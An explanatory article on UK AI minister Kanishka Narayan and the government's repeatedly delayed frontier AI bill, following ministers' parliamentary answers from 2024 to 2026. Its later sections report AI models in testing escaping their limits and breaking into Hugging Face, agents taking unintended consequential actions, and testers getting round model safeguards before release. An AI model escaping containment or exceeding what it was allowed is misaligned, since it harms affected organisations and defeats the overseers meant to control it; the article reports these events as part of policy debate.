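# Kanishka Narayan and the UK's delayed frontier AI bill

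## What Labour promised in 2024, and where the bill stood when Narayan took office

Kanishka Narayan has been the United Kingdom's minister for artificial intelligence since September 2025. His party, Labour, won the July 2024 general election on a manifesto that promised binding rules for the few companies building the most powerful AI models, and Narayan is responsible for telling Parliament what has happened to that promise. By December 2026 the government had neither introduced such a bill nor published the text of one. In November 2026, MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee reported in *Guardrails for growth* (2026) that the UK has no legislative framework for the safety of frontier AI.

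### Frontier AI and the voluntary commitments

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at any given time. A handful of companies make them, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The idea of regulating frontier AI separately took hold in Britain in 2023. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025), a history of British AI regulation from the Centre for the Governance of AI, sets out the reasoning. The models most likely to help somebody mount a cyberattack or biological attack also took the most computing power to train, so a government could regulate only a few developers and leave most AI firms alone. Critics replied that such rules would centralise power and draw effort towards speculative risks.

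Conservative governments had until then preferred to regulate AI at the point of use. Under that approach, existing regulators apply existing law to what an AI system does in a given setting, such as hiring or lending, and nobody regulates how the model is made. Ritchie and colleagues think this leaves a gap, because a developer can adjust a model's training data or teach it to refuse dangerous requests, while a firm that only uses the model can do neither. They also concede that a country of Britain's size risks companies leaving its market rather than complying with rules they dislike.

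Rishi Sunak, the Conservative prime minister, settled for a testing body and voluntary promises. At the summit he hosted at Bletchley Park in November 2023, governments and developers agreed to work together on testing models, and Sunak's government turned its AI taskforce into the AI Safety Institute, backed by £100 million. (The institute became the AI Security Institute in February 2025; both names are abbreviated AISI.) At the next summit, in Seoul six months later, companies including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI promised to write and implement safety frameworks, which are policies for keeping the risks from their frontier systems tolerable.

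AISI tests frontier models for dangerous abilities, sometimes before their public release, but it is not a regulator and has no legal power to make companies hand over a model. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee pointed out that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee that AISI will see a new model before release, or that anyone will act when AISI and the company disagree about the model's safety.

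According to Ritchie and colleagues, Peter Kyle, then Labour's shadow technology minister, responded to the Bletchley summit by calling for binding requirements and mocking Sunak as an "inaction man". The parties were closer than his criticism implied. In February 2024 the Conservative government accepted that every jurisdiction would eventually want mandatory measures on the most capable systems, and argued only that it was too early to introduce them.

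### The manifesto and the King's Speech

In *Change*, its manifesto for the July 2024 election, Labour promised to introduce "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". The same sentence promised a ban on creating sexually explicit deepfakes, in a passage about regulators who are ill-equipped for new technology. Labour gave no date for introducing the regulation.

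The King's Speech, which ministers write and the monarch reads out, opens a parliamentary session and lists the bills the government plans for it. In the speech of 17 July 2024, which the Prime Minister's Office published as *The King's Speech 2024* (2024), the government said it would "seek to establish the appropriate legislation", which would impose requirements on developers of the most powerful AI models.

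The speech weakened the commitment mostly through its verb. A requirement set by statute binds a company just as "binding regulation" does, so the intended effect had hardly changed. But a government that will "seek to establish the appropriate legislation" has promised only to try, and has not said what form of law would be appropriate. In the sentence immediately before, the government "will legislate" on employment rights, and the official text names the Employment Rights Bill in brackets. Most of the legislative commitments in the speech are followed by a named bill in this way, but the one on AI is not.

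Coulter's Reuters report, *Britain's new government aims to regulate most powerful AI models*, said the government had stopped short of proposing any specific law in its programme of more than 35 bills. Bird & Bird's *Labour's plans for AI regulation in the King's speech* reported that the background briefing notes didn't describe what the legislation would contain either.

### What Kyle said the bill would do

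Kyle, by now technology secretary, gave some of the missing detail nine days later in a written statement, which UK Parliament published as *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2024). He linked the King's Speech to the manifesto commitment and said the legislation would put AISI on a statutory footing, giving it a permanent remit under an Act of Parliament. The new rules would apply to the small number of developers of the most powerful models, not to people and firms that only used AI. Kyle also promised to consult on the proposals "shortly". As its title suggests, most of the statement concerns a plan for economic growth through AI, which Kyle had commissioned from the technology entrepreneur Matt Clifford.

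Kyle gave the fullest public account of the bill at a Financial Times conference in November 2024. He said that the existing voluntary agreement on testing was working, and that the bill would make such agreements with the leading developers legally binding. It would also turn AISI from a part of his department into an arm's-length body, which the government funds but does not direct day to day. According to Bird & Bird, he had made a similar proposal in opposition in February 2024, for a statutory code requiring companies to share their testing data.

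Kyle meant the bill to be small. He assured technology firms that it would not become a "Christmas tree bill", the Westminster name for a bill to which everybody adds a favourite measure, Computing reported. *UK's AI safety code won't be stricter when made law* (Hersey, 2024) reported that in December he told a parliamentary committee that developers would face no stricter conditions on safety testing under the law than under the voluntary framework. The government took a similar line in its reply to a Commons committee on the governance of AI, describing the statutory footing as a way to strengthen AISI's voluntary collaboration with developers, according to SCL's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report*.

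The bill Kyle described in 2024 would have required little that companies had not already agreed to. But it would have made those commitments enforceable, so a developer could no longer withdraw from testing when it became inconvenient.

Kyle was less exact about timing than the headlines were. He said that legislation would come in the next year. Tech Monitor took this to mean that he would present the bill in the current parliamentary session. The Financial Times text, which Slashdot carried as *UK Will Legislate Against AI Risks in Next Year, Pledges Kyle*, describes a commitment to legislate in the current parliament. A session usually lasts about a year, sometimes longer, but a parliament can last five, so the Financial Times version gave Kyle until 2029.

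### The delay of 2025

The first delay came within weeks. City AM's report *UK government aligns with US with AI regulation delays* cited three Labour sources as saying that the bill, once due before Christmas 2024, would wait until at least the summer of 2025. The report attributed the delay to ministers' reluctance to discourage American technology companies from investing in Britain after Donald Trump returned to the presidency in January 2025 with a deregulatory programme.

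Events that winter fit the explanation. At a summit in Paris in February 2025, the American vice-president, JD Vance, criticised European AI rules as excessive, and the UK declined to sign the summit's declaration. In *UK government expected to delay AI bill to align with the US* (2025), the law firm Lewis Silkin interpreted this as a move closer to the American position. The same month, AISI changed "Safety" to "Security" in its name. In a letter to the chair of the Commons science committee, Kyle (2025) said the new name better reflected its focus on risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and fraud. Ritchie and colleagues suspect a wish to match the language of American allies also played a part, but say the institute's fundamental objectives did not change.

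Ritchie and colleagues quote Kyle as saying that these companies outspend the entire British state on innovation, and that ministers must deal with them using the "statecraft" once reserved for other countries. These remarks do not amount to an admission that he held back the bill for Washington's sake, and the direct evidence for that claim still comes from anonymous sources.

Copyright was a second obstacle. Musicians, writers and other creative workers objected to AI companies training models on their work without permission, and their supporters in Parliament pressed the issue in debates on a separate measure, the Data (Use and Access) Bill. It became law on 19 June 2025, and Osborne Clarke's *Regulatory Outlook* noted that it contained very little about AI and copyright. The government instead took on a duty to report on the policy options within nine months. Any AI bill would give the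 same campaigners another chance to press amendments, so a minister who had promised a bill without extra provisions might prefer to wait.

Ministers preferred to attribute the delay to Kyle's decision to seek a more comprehensive package instead of the narrow bill. The news site Transformer, in *Britain's new AI minister actually 'gets' AI*, called this the ostensible reason and also mentioned the suggestion that he was anxious not to anger the Trump administration. Both explanations can be true, because a wider bill takes longer to prepare, which gives a government that wants more time good reason to widen it.

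By the summer, ministers were telling Parliament very little about the bill. On 25 June 2025 an MP asked in the Commons when Kyle planned to bring forward legislative proposals on AI. Chris Bryant, a minister in the technology department, replied, "As soon as we have legislative proposals on AI, we will introduce them". The exchange, which the parliamentary monitoring site Westminster Brief reproduces as *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), contains no date for a bill and no description of one. Taken literally, Bryant's reply means that the government had no proposals ready, eleven months after Kyle had promised to consult on them shortly.

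On 21 July 2025, the minister told the House of Lords that the government was preparing a consultation and that it "will be launched", but he gave no date for that either. The peer who had asked the question said he had hoped to read the consultation over the summer, according to the transcript on Westminster Brief. The minister spoke of "a more widespread AI Bill" and said it would be very wrong to rush it. He still said that existing regulators should deal with most AI systems, but he accepted that some questions cut across all of them and said the consultation would cover those.

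Another peer said that Google had released its Gemini 2.5 model in March without the safety card that companies had promised to publish, a document explaining how a model was tested and by whom. The peer asked whether this weakness in the voluntary system strengthened the case for putting safety testing on a statutory basis. The minister described AISI's work with companies but did not answer the question about statute. The minister also did not mention Kyle's original proposal to make the testing agreements binding, which would have been the obvious reply.

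### Narayan's appointment

Keir Starmer, the prime minister, reshuffled his government in early September 2025. Kyle moved to the business department and Liz Kendall replaced him as technology secretary. That week, the PoliticsHome opinion article *The stakes are too high* (2025) urged her to deliver the promised bill without further delay. Narayan became a minister under her, responsible for AI and online safety. His official biography, *The Rt Hon Kanishka Narayan MP*, dates his appointment as a parliamentary under-secretary of state, the most junior ministerial rank, to 7 September 2025. He held that rank until his promotion in July 2026.

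Narayan was 35 and had been the MP for the Vale of Glamorgan, in south Wales, for little more than a year. According to Transformer's profile, he moved from Bihar in India to Cardiff at 12, went to Eton on a scholarship and read philosophy, politics and economics at Oxford. He joined the civil service, left in 2016 for the investment bank Lazard, and later worked for the venture capital firm Atomico and for Clocktower, which invests in financial technology. While working as an investor, he also advised Labour's front bench as the party's head of tech policy.

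Most of what Narayan had said publicly about AI concerned adoption, particularly how to spread the gains beyond London. He backed AI growth zones, areas the government marks out for data centres, and wanted one in his constituency. Transformer reports that he also told researchers and business leaders at a conference on open problems in AI in late 2024 that catastrophic risks and nearer, smaller ones both deserved attention. Tommy Shaffer Shane of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a think tank, told Transformer that he had discussed loss of control over AI models with Narayan and found him "concerned, open-minded".

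Transformer's main funder, Open Philanthropy, also funds much work on AI risk, and Narayan's head of office had been a fellow there, as the site discloses. These ties may have influenced the site's favourable profile of him. The profile calls the bill "repeatedly delayed" and reports that the industry expected a consultation within weeks, but it does not quote Narayan on whether Britain should have such a law.

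### How ministers answer Parliament

Since then, Narayan has commented on the bill mostly in Parliament, and the form of an answer affects how much one can read into it.

MPs and peers submit written questions to a government department. A minister replies in writing, usually within a couple of weeks, and Parliament publishes both the question and the answer. Parallel Parliament's *Laboratory for AI Security Research* (2025) gives a typical example, a question to the technology department on 18 December 2024 that Lord Vallance, then a minister there, answered on 6 January. Members put oral questions to ministers in the chamber. The minister knows the opening question in advance and reads or recites a prepared reply, but does not see the wording of the follow-ups, which may stray from the topic. On 25 June, Bryant had prepared his one sentence about legislative proposals, but not his comparison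 of his questioner to Eeyore a minute later. Westminster Hall debates take place in a second, smaller Commons debating room. Backbench MPs choose the subject and speak on it, often for an hour or more, and a minister responds at the end. The debate cannot change the law or compel the government to act.

Civil servants draft a minister's written answers, opening replies and most of the closing speech in a debate, and the minister approves them. Because a minister answers for the whole government, the drafts have to be accurate and consistent with what other ministers have said and what Downing Street has cleared. The same sentence can therefore appear in a dozen answers over several months. This repetition is good evidence of what the government had agreed to say, but poor evidence of what Narayan himself thinks. When a familiar phrase disappears, somebody has usually decided to drop it. Narayan's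 own judgement is more likely to show in his answers to follow-up questions and his replies to interruptions during a debate.

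## Narayan's answers as a junior minister, September 2025 to July 2026

The government's wording on the consultation was the first to change after Narayan's appointment. In July 2025 its minister in the Lords said it was "preparing a consultation on AI legislation", in answer to Lord Holmes of Richmond, a Conservative peer who wants a general law on AI (Hansard, *Artificial Intelligence Legislation*, 2025). On 17 November Lord Holmes asked again when the government would publish the consultation and introduce a bill.

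Baroness Lloyd of Effra, a junior minister in both the business and technology departments, answered that the government "do not speculate on legislation ahead of future parliamentary Sessions". She promised to tell Parliament the timing of "any consultations ahead of bringing forward any legislation", according to Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence Legislation* (2025). The word "any" meant that she had committed ministers to neither a consultation nor a bill. Her one stated reason for waiting was that talks with peers about copyright would start the next day and it would be premature to decide on legislation before they ended.

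### The Westminster Hall debate and the January answer

Narayan took the same position on 10 December 2025, in a Westminster Hall debate on AI safety secured by Iqbal Mohamed, the independent MP for Dewsbury and Batley. Anneliese Dodds, the Labour MP for Oxford East, asked him to commit to an AI bill and give a timeline. She asked whether the bill would require evaluations of frontier models before release and make companies disclose more about safety. She also doubted the government's assurance that AI companies were keeping to their international agreements. She argued that regulation would help adoption, citing research in which 72% of the public said they would feel more comfortable with AI if it were properly regulated.

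In reply, Narayan acknowledged the interest in "the Government's proposals for new cross-cutting AI regulation", according to Hansard's *AI Safety* (2025). He said that the government does not speculate on legislation, and promised to update Parliament on the timings of "any consultation ahead of bringing forward any legislation". He gave no timeline and did not say whether the bill would require evaluations. His mention of proposals implied that the government still had some. The rest of his answer repeated Lloyd's wording from three weeks earlier, with one plural noun made singular, so it was the department's line and does not show whether he wanted a bill himself.

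Ministers of every party decline to reveal what the next King's Speech will contain, although this government had discussed its AI bill in July despite that convention. By treating the bill as a matter for a future session, ministers also in effect conceded that it would not arrive in the current one, which had opened in July 2024.

Some of the bill's supporters in the Labour Party were impatient. That month LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025) quoted the manifesto promise and blamed "competing priorities" for the slow progress. The article went well beyond Kyle's plan by calling for Britain to lead negotiations on an international ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people at every cognitive task. Narayan said in a written answer of 3 December that the possibility of superintelligence "must be taken seriously"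 despite the uncertainty, and the House of Lords Library quotes him as saying that many experts take loss of control over AI seriously.

The next written question, on 12 January 2026, had three parts: what progress the department had made on an AI bill, what timetable it had set, and what it was doing in the meantime. Narayan replied on 19 January, answering the first two parts with the single sentence about not speculating. The rest of his answer covered interim steps, including new offences for intimate images and "nudification" apps, which produce fake nude pictures of real people. This time he did not mention a consultation. A week later the Liberal Democrat peer Lord Clement-Jones complained that 18 months after the election the government had produced neither the consultation nor a draft bill (Hansard, *Superintelligent AI*, 2026).

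### Regulation at the point of use

Like most of Narayan's answers, the one in January relied on regulation at the point of use. He had said in the December debate that AI is a general-purpose technology, so its risks depend on what people do with it, and regulators can act most easily where it is used. He also named the laws that already apply: data protection and equality law cover systems that help decide who gets a job or a loan, competition law covers price-fixing by algorithms, and the Online Safety Act 2023 makes platforms manage illegal and harmful content, including content from AI services.

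This is a case against a general AI law of the kind Lord Holmes wants, but it has less bearing on a frontier AI bill. Narayan's standard sentence applied the approach only to the "vast majority" of AI systems, and Kyle had designed his bill for the small remainder. Narayan repeated the sentence on 28 April 2026 in a written answer to a question about whether to require independent safety assessments before anyone develops AI systems with dangerous offensive capabilities, which an approach for most AI systems does not settle.

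Critics also doubted that the approach works for everyday uses of AI. In July 2025 Lord Holmes had given the example of recruitment, where he said no competent regulator existed. An applicant rejected by an AI system may never learn that AI was involved. Sarah Russell, a Labour MP and equality lawyer, told Narayan in December that she knew of no British cases about the kind of algorithmic bias she was describing. Narayan replied that nobody had pointed out a gap in equality law to him, and offered to look at any she found. The lack of cases is a reason to ask whether victims can detect the bias, though equality law may still deter biased systems.

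The Joint Committee on Human Rights questioned him at greater length on 25 February 2026 (*Human Rights and the regulation of artificial intelligence*, 2026). Baroness Chakrabarti asked which regulators could block an AI system before its deployment. Narayan gave one example, the conditions on automated decisions in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, and said that most other regulators check compliance after release. When she pointed out that medicines need approval before release, he said he thought AI was more like the internet, and that AISI's testing before release complemented enforcement afterwards.

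Dame Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, asked about the review of gaps in AI regulation that the previous committee had requested in 2023. Narayan said he had not seen any single review of that kind. He said his department looked for gaps one type of harm at a time, and had found that the Online Safety Act did not cover chatbots that neither search the live internet nor connect users with each other. Ministers had therefore sought powers in the Crime and Policing Bill to bring those chatbots under the Act. He could not say whether regulators outside his department had also looked for gaps.

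Working from particular harms lets ministers write a narrow rule for a known problem, as they did with chatbots. But it starts from harms people have already suffered, and Kyle's bill dealt with dangers no government would want to wait for, such as AI help with a biological attack. Narayan, who had just returned from an AI summit in Delhi, told the committee that international discussion had moved since Bletchley from abstract, long-term questions to the harms people experience now. He called the shift "very helpful" and the Bletchley summit "a very insular, elite conversation".

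### AISI's status in February 2026

At the same hearing, Onwurah asked whether the government planned to put AISI on a statutory footing. Narayan said AISI had unparalleled access to models before release. He said he had seen "no reason to suggest that its institutional design requires reform" to improve that access, but would keep the question under review.

Kyle had promised this reform in July 2024. Narayan did not mention the plan or explain what had happened to it. The department had become vague about it before he arrived. When an MP asked in July 2025 whether Kyle would give AISI statutory powers, Narayan's predecessor, Feryal Clark, began her reply with the economic benefits of AI and regulation at the point of use, according to Parallel Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025).

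Narayan judged a statute by whether it would give AISI more access. Kyle's plan for binding agreements would also have protected the access AISI already had. That access was good in February 2026, but this is little evidence of how long it would last.

### The AI Growth Lab and the King's Speech of 2026

The government did consult on another AI proposal that winter. The AI Growth Lab would let firms test AI products under temporarily modified regulations, with close supervision by regulators. Narayan told MPs in December that it would help to build trust by giving firms a safe space to experiment. By February the department had consulted on the design but not settled it. Narayan told the human rights committee that the department had used the consultation to ask which protections the lab should never relax. He said that human rights, workers' rights and intellectual property were "top of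 mind" for him as red lines.

The next legislative programme included powers for schemes of this kind. *The King's Speech 2026*, published by the Prime Minister's Office and dated 13 May, lists 37 bills, including drafts, none of them a frontier AI bill. The speech does not mention artificial intelligence, whereas in the 2024 speech the government had promised to seek appropriate legislation. The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, called the omission conspicuous in *King's Speech signals diffuse UK digital policy agenda but no AI bill*.

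The programme does contain the Regulating for Growth Bill, which ministers also call the regulation for growth bill. It would strengthen the duty on certain regulators, such as the Environment Agency and the Health and Safety Executive, to consider economic growth, and let ministers give them strategic directions. It would also allow "sandboxes", controlled trials during which the government can modify or suspend existing laws. If a trial succeeded, ministers could quickly make the legal changes permanent. AI is one of the technologies the government wants to test in this way.

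According to the background notes, the bill "is not about deregulation", and the trials would have safeguards for consumers, workers and human rights. That list omits intellectual property, one of Narayan's three red lines. The list is only illustrative, so the omission may mean nothing, but creative workers already arguing with the government about copyright had reason to check whether the safeguards would cover it.

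In a Lords exchange on AI legislation on 16 July, the minister began by pointing to this bill, according to Westminster Brief. The department now had an AI bill to cite, but it was meant to relax rules for firms trying out new products and would place no requirements on the developers of frontier models.

### Oral questions on 20 May

By technology questions on 20 May 2026, Narayan could also no longer reasonably give his usual answer, which was to decline to speculate about the new session's programme, because the King had read it out a week earlier. Mohamed asked what the government was doing to ensure responsible AI development. Narayan mentioned AISI, the growing industry that checks and certifies AI systems, and regulation at the point of use, according to Hansard (2026).

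Mohamed then cited warnings that advanced AI could pose existential risks comparable to nuclear or biological ones. He asked whether Narayan agreed that voluntary commitments through AISI were insufficient, and what the government would do to replace them with enforceable standards. Narayan pointed to existing regulation, AISI's international standing and the new chatbot powers, which are now law in the Crime and Policing Act 2026. He described companies' commitments as "some voluntary requirements on top of that", but did not say whether they were enough.

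Dodds then said that AISI's analysis before release had not prevented Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, from producing more than 3 million sexualised images. She said that even Steve Bannon, the former Trump strategist, was now calling for mandatory vetting of models before release, and asked whether it was time to review the voluntary approach. Narayan answered that many of the images were already illegal and that the government would enforce the law. He added that "we have ongoing conversations on further policy", the closest he came that day to suggesting that the position might change.

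Victoria Collins, the Liberal Democrat spokesperson, complained that the government had no coherent AI strategy and ended by asking, "Where is the Government's AI Bill?" Narayan answered the complaint without mentioning a bill. He said the government had delivered 75% of its AI opportunities action plan and that technology was reviving British productivity.

Two weeks later Lord Holmes renewed his call in the Lords for a "cross-sector, principles-based, outcomes-focused AI regulation Bill" (Hansard, 2026). He wanted common principles for every use of AI, whereas Dodds wanted compulsory checks on a few powerful models. A minister could therefore give Holmes a serious reply by defending point-of-use regulation without addressing Dodds's demand.

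### Growth zones, sovereign AI and the "ladder"

Narayan gave MPs his fullest account of his growth policy on 8 July 2026, shortly before Starmer left office. His evidence appears in the Business and Trade Committee's *Artificial Intelligence, business and the future of the workforce* (2026). He wanted to concentrate on spreading the use of AI across Britain, and to compete in invention only in selected fields such as drug discovery and computer vision. The government would not spend large sums building its own frontier language model.

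Narayan described a three-step "ladder of strategic leverage", which he had first outlined to the human rights committee in February. The first step is for Britain to obtain enough of what it cannot make, above all the advanced chips that train and run AI models. He said he had negotiated for 100,000 of them. The second is to buy from several suppliers, so that no single company or country can dictate terms. The third is to build its own technology in a few areas, including chips for running trained AI models.

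The first step includes AI growth zones, where the government speeds up planning and permits for data centres. In the December debate Narayan named zones in north and south Wales, Oxfordshire and the north-east of England, and by July he was also citing one in Scotland. He said the programme had attracted more than £28 billion of private investment and used almost no public money.

Liam Byrne, the committee's chair, asked Narayan about Baroness Kidron's objection that the zones mainly benefit American companies, which get cheap electricity. Narayan accepted much of the premise. He said that between 70% and 75% of a data centre's value goes to chips, which foreign companies make. But he argued that British firms could not develop AI for the health service or national security without computing power in Britain. He hoped that in three to five years the country would no longer be filling its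 data centres with foreign chips.

The sovereign AI unit is meant to help with the last step. The government gave it almost £500 million to invest in British AI companies and provide them with computing power. In February Narayan called the unit "very nascent" and said it was still hiring staff. A minister told the Lords, in the exchange on Westminster Brief, that by 16 June the unit had invested in firms including Ineffable Intelligence and Cosine, and the government had added a £1.1 billion plan for AI hardware.

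This bears on the delayed bill because Narayan saw dependence on foreign companies as a limit on what Britain could demand of them. He told Byrne that success would give the country "more ability to shape technology in the light of our values". Governments usually do that through regulation, but Narayan wanted Britain to build up its bargaining power, which would take years on his own timetable for chips.

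The label "growth-first" fits this approach for frontier developers, but less clearly for online harms. Narayan told the December debate that the government sought to "balance growth and safety", and in February he said that people too often treated innovation and safety as a trade-off. He had a fair claim to balance on online harms. While promoting the industry, the government also created offences, took powers over chatbots and made self-harm content a priority for platforms to remove. For frontier developers, he could point only to voluntary testing as a safety measure, while the government pursued growth through growth zones, public investment and a bill to relax regulation.

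### The argument over testing in July

The June exchange in the Lords had strengthened the case for a testing law. One peer said that AISI had found ways around the safeguards on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos models before their release, and that Anthropic had gone ahead anyway. The peer wanted AISI to have a statutory power to delay or prevent such launches. The minister replied that sector regulators were best placed to handle AI risks in their own fields, which leaves open who would handle a dangerous model before anyone used it.

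Narayan gave a better answer on 8 July to a similar point from Charlie Maynard, an MP on the business committee. Maynard said AISI could not compel companies to hand over models, so Britain relied on the "good graces" of the Americans. Narayan replied that good testing before release mattered more than legislation. He knew of no country outside the United States that had obtained early access to models by statute. He said Britain was the only country outside the United States that could test the closed models of Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI before deployment, and that it had gained this access by building up AISI's expertise. He argued that anyone who wanted to change the arrangement should show that the access would survive.

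Narayan was "not at all ruling out" a statutory footing, and said it might at some point be a helpful improvement. This was more open than his answer in February, when he had seen no reason for reform. He also called Britain's access "very tenuous", which is a reason to secure it by law but also a reason to avoid antagonising the companies that grant it. He drew the second conclusion, but did not cite any company that had threatened to stop cooperating. The lack of foreign precedents shows only that other governments have not secured access this way. His stronger point was that none of these companies is in Britain "from an incorporation or training point of view", which would make a British law harder to enforce against them. The point is weaker for Google DeepMind, since many of the people behind its Gemini models work in London, as Narayan had told the human rights committee in February.

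Maynard then quoted a warning from a report by AISI, Narayan's department and outside experts that without government intervention AI could cause "potentially even existential harms". Narayan called that scenario improbable but serious enough to act on, and described the risks from AI as the most important facing the country. Five months earlier he had welcomed the move away from long-term risk. In July he proposed studying the models closely and making society more resilient, since Britain could not stop American companies from releasing them and had no authority over the capable models that Chinese developers were making freely available.

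That is a serious objection to giving AISI a veto over releases, but a weaker one to Kyle's more modest plan to make the existing testing agreements binding. Narayan's main reason for leaving those agreements voluntary was that they were working. When Kyle promised in a speech to make them law, he also said they were working.

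## In Cabinet: the case against a bill, July to early October 2026

Andy Burnham replaced Keir Starmer as prime minister in the week of 20 July 2026. He promoted Narayan to Minister of State, one rank above his old post, and made him the first AI minister to attend Cabinet. Narayan called this a sign of Burnham's "deep commitment to AI's importance", according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Kanishka Narayan becomes the UK's first cabinet-level AI minister*. Khan (2026) reported in *The UK Is Dangerously Unprepared For AI* that Burnham has said he needed persuading to have a Cabinet minister for AI.

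Burnham also abolished the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which Kyle ran when he promised the bill. Its AI work moved to a new Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade (BIST) under Jonathan Reynolds, while other departments took over online safety and digital duties. Liz Kendall left her post as technology secretary, and Lord Vallance stepped down as science minister, citing personal reasons. *House of Lords questions Andy Burnham's AI plans* (Saran, 2026) reports that peers soon used an urgent question on the abolition to press the new government about its funding and strategy for AI and science.

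### Responsibility for the bill

Until July one department was responsible for the frontier AI bill, and its secretary of state would have introduced it. After the reshuffle Reynolds ran BIST, which had inherited AI policy, but Narayan worked for both BIST and the Cabinet Office, which coordinates government business. He issued his main statement and a letter on AI regulation in September from the Cabinet Office. Both departments then published his speech of 12 October, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (Narayan, 2026). These arrangements do not make clear which minister would have introduced a bill, but the chairs of two Commons committees wrote to Narayan about it.

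The promotion gave him more say over policy, but not control of the legislative programme. A minister who attends Cabinet without being a full member can argue for a bill there, but still needs colleagues to agree to it and find time for it in Parliament. A change of prime minister does not end a parliamentary session, so Burnham inherited the programme of May 2026, which contained no frontier AI bill, though he could have added one.

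Narayan's words also became somewhat better evidence of what he thought. As a junior minister he had often repeated a line other ministers used too. He was now the government's leading voice on AI, and he made some of his most revealing remarks that autumn while answering journalists at a party conference.

### Pressure after the summer's incidents

On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had escaped the limits of the test and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Meta reported a similar case in August. Britain had still not announced compulsory testing before release, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents*. Narayan had told MPs on 8 July, before OpenAI's disclosure, that legislation might eventually form part of the government's approach, so they had reason to ask whether his view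 had changed.

In a letter to Narayan on 4 September, Onwurah, the science committee's chair, asked whether the government thought companies' voluntary commitments "remain sufficient in light of this incident" or was considering statutory requirements (*AI safety and ARIA governance*, House of Commons, 2026). She also asked what rules there were for reporting such incidents, whether he thought them adequate, and how confident the government was that developers were testing their models thoroughly before release.

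The second half of her letter concerned Matt Clifford, who had written the AI action plan that Kyle commissioned. Clifford chaired ARIA, a public body that funds cutting-edge research, and had just taken a global lobbying role with Anthropic. Onwurah called his plan to keep both jobs a clear conflict of interest. The appointment gave MPs another reason to ask how independent the government was of the companies it might regulate, though it doesn't directly affect whether Britain needs a frontier AI law.

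Narayan made a written statement to Parliament on 7 September, published as *Artificial intelligence update* (Narayan, 2026). Because it was written, MPs could not question him in the chamber. He told them that OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI had all reported AI agents taking consequential actions that their operators had not intended. AISI had stopped the relevant work after its own incident, investigated, and published the results.

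Narayan said that existing security practices and comprehensive monitoring "would have almost certainly prevented these incidents", all of which had happened in testing or development environments, some with safeguards deliberately reduced. But he also warned that if capabilities advanced faster than the means of controlling them, they could pose a significant risk to public safety and national security. He reported that in AISI's tests since late 2024, the length of the cyber tasks that models could reliably finish had been doubling every five months, and that most of the newest models were well ahead of that trend.

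Most of the measures he listed concerned defence and recovery. The government had committed £115 million to two programmes, one on AI biosecurity and the other to build the capability to respond to incidents involving AI agents. It was spending £210 million on cyber security for public services and a further £90 million over three years on cyber security for the wider economy. The only bill he named was the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which would require organisations running critical services such as energy, health and transport to manage cyber threats. He also said ministers would consider whether to strengthen protections for autonomous AI through existing cyber guidance or a forthcoming statutory code of practice.

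These measures fit poorly with Narayan's explanation of the incidents. He said they happened because capable models were running without sufficiently robust controls, which is a failure by whoever was running them. The cyber bill, as he described it, puts duties on the organisations that such a model might attack. He acknowledged that the organisations affected over the summer had already met their own countries' cyber security standards. Better defences would still be useful, particularly against developers and criminals beyond the reach of British law. But if known precautions would have prevented the incidents, the question is how to make developers take them, and Narayan did not say whether he still thought voluntary commitments were enough.

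Figueiredo (2026), in *UK needs regulation to tackle superintelligent AI, researchers, lawmakers say*, reported that researchers and lawmakers at an event in Parliament on the same day called for further measures. They wanted licences for advanced AI, a statutory footing for AISI, and safeguards in the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which the government already had in progress.

Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, introduced the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill, drafted by ControlAI, a non-profit that campaigns on the risk of extinction from AI. The bill would outlaw the development of AI capable of seriously damaging national security by displacing or circumventing human authorities, according to Out-Law's *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI*. It would also monitor and restrict the precursors to such systems, with possible penalties of large fines or imprisonment, and require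 the government to seek a worldwide ban. Sobel told MPs that a superintelligent system would be "a rogue power stationed inside our data centres".

He introduced it as a private member's bill, meaning one from an MP who is not a minister. Such bills rarely become law, because they get little parliamentary time and usually lack the government's support. Sobel's proposal was also very different from Kyle's, which would have enforced testing agreements that companies had already made. Sobel wanted to prohibit a kind of system nobody had yet built, and would have needed a way to recognise it during development. A minister could therefore have sound objections to Sobel's bill and still support Kyle's.

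### What Narayan said in September

Liam Byrne, chair of the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, wrote to Narayan on 16 September about the government's approach to AI regulation. Narayan (2026) replied a week later that he was "happy to confirm" he had not sent Cabinet colleagues a letter on AI regulation the previous week. To explain the government's approach, he enclosed an article he had published in The Times. His denial covered only one letter in one week, and it does not show whether ministers were discussing a bill by other means.

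Narayan told Byrne that the government's overriding priority was the safety and security of the British people. He said it would keep examining how existing institutions and regulations needed to respond, and was "keeping the full range of potential interventions under consideration". That range could include a law on frontier AI, but the phrase was broad enough to cover almost anything, so it left the question as open as his evidence in July had. Narayan gave no new argument against a bill and did not indicate what would persuade the government to introduce one.

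His argument about growth had changed little since the summer. He told The Sunday Times that Britain had "basically sat out the tech revolution" for 15 years and had become less productive and more dependent on the United States (reported in Eastern Eye, *Britain must shape AI future, not rely on others, says Kanishka Narayan*). He wanted investment in chips, data centres and British companies so that the country could use foreign technology on its own terms. Britain aims to triple its data centre capacity by 2030.

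Narayan also said in that interview that people were "right to be worried" about AI, and he would not promise an easy transition. He compared AI to the industrial revolution and said that institutions and regulation could reduce the disruption, so he did not treat all regulation as an obstacle to growth. But he was mainly discussing disruption to jobs, which has little to do with whether a developer should have to submit a new model for testing. His example was a hairdresser in Newcastle who became an AI procurement apprentice on a higher salary after recruitment software identified her customer service skills.

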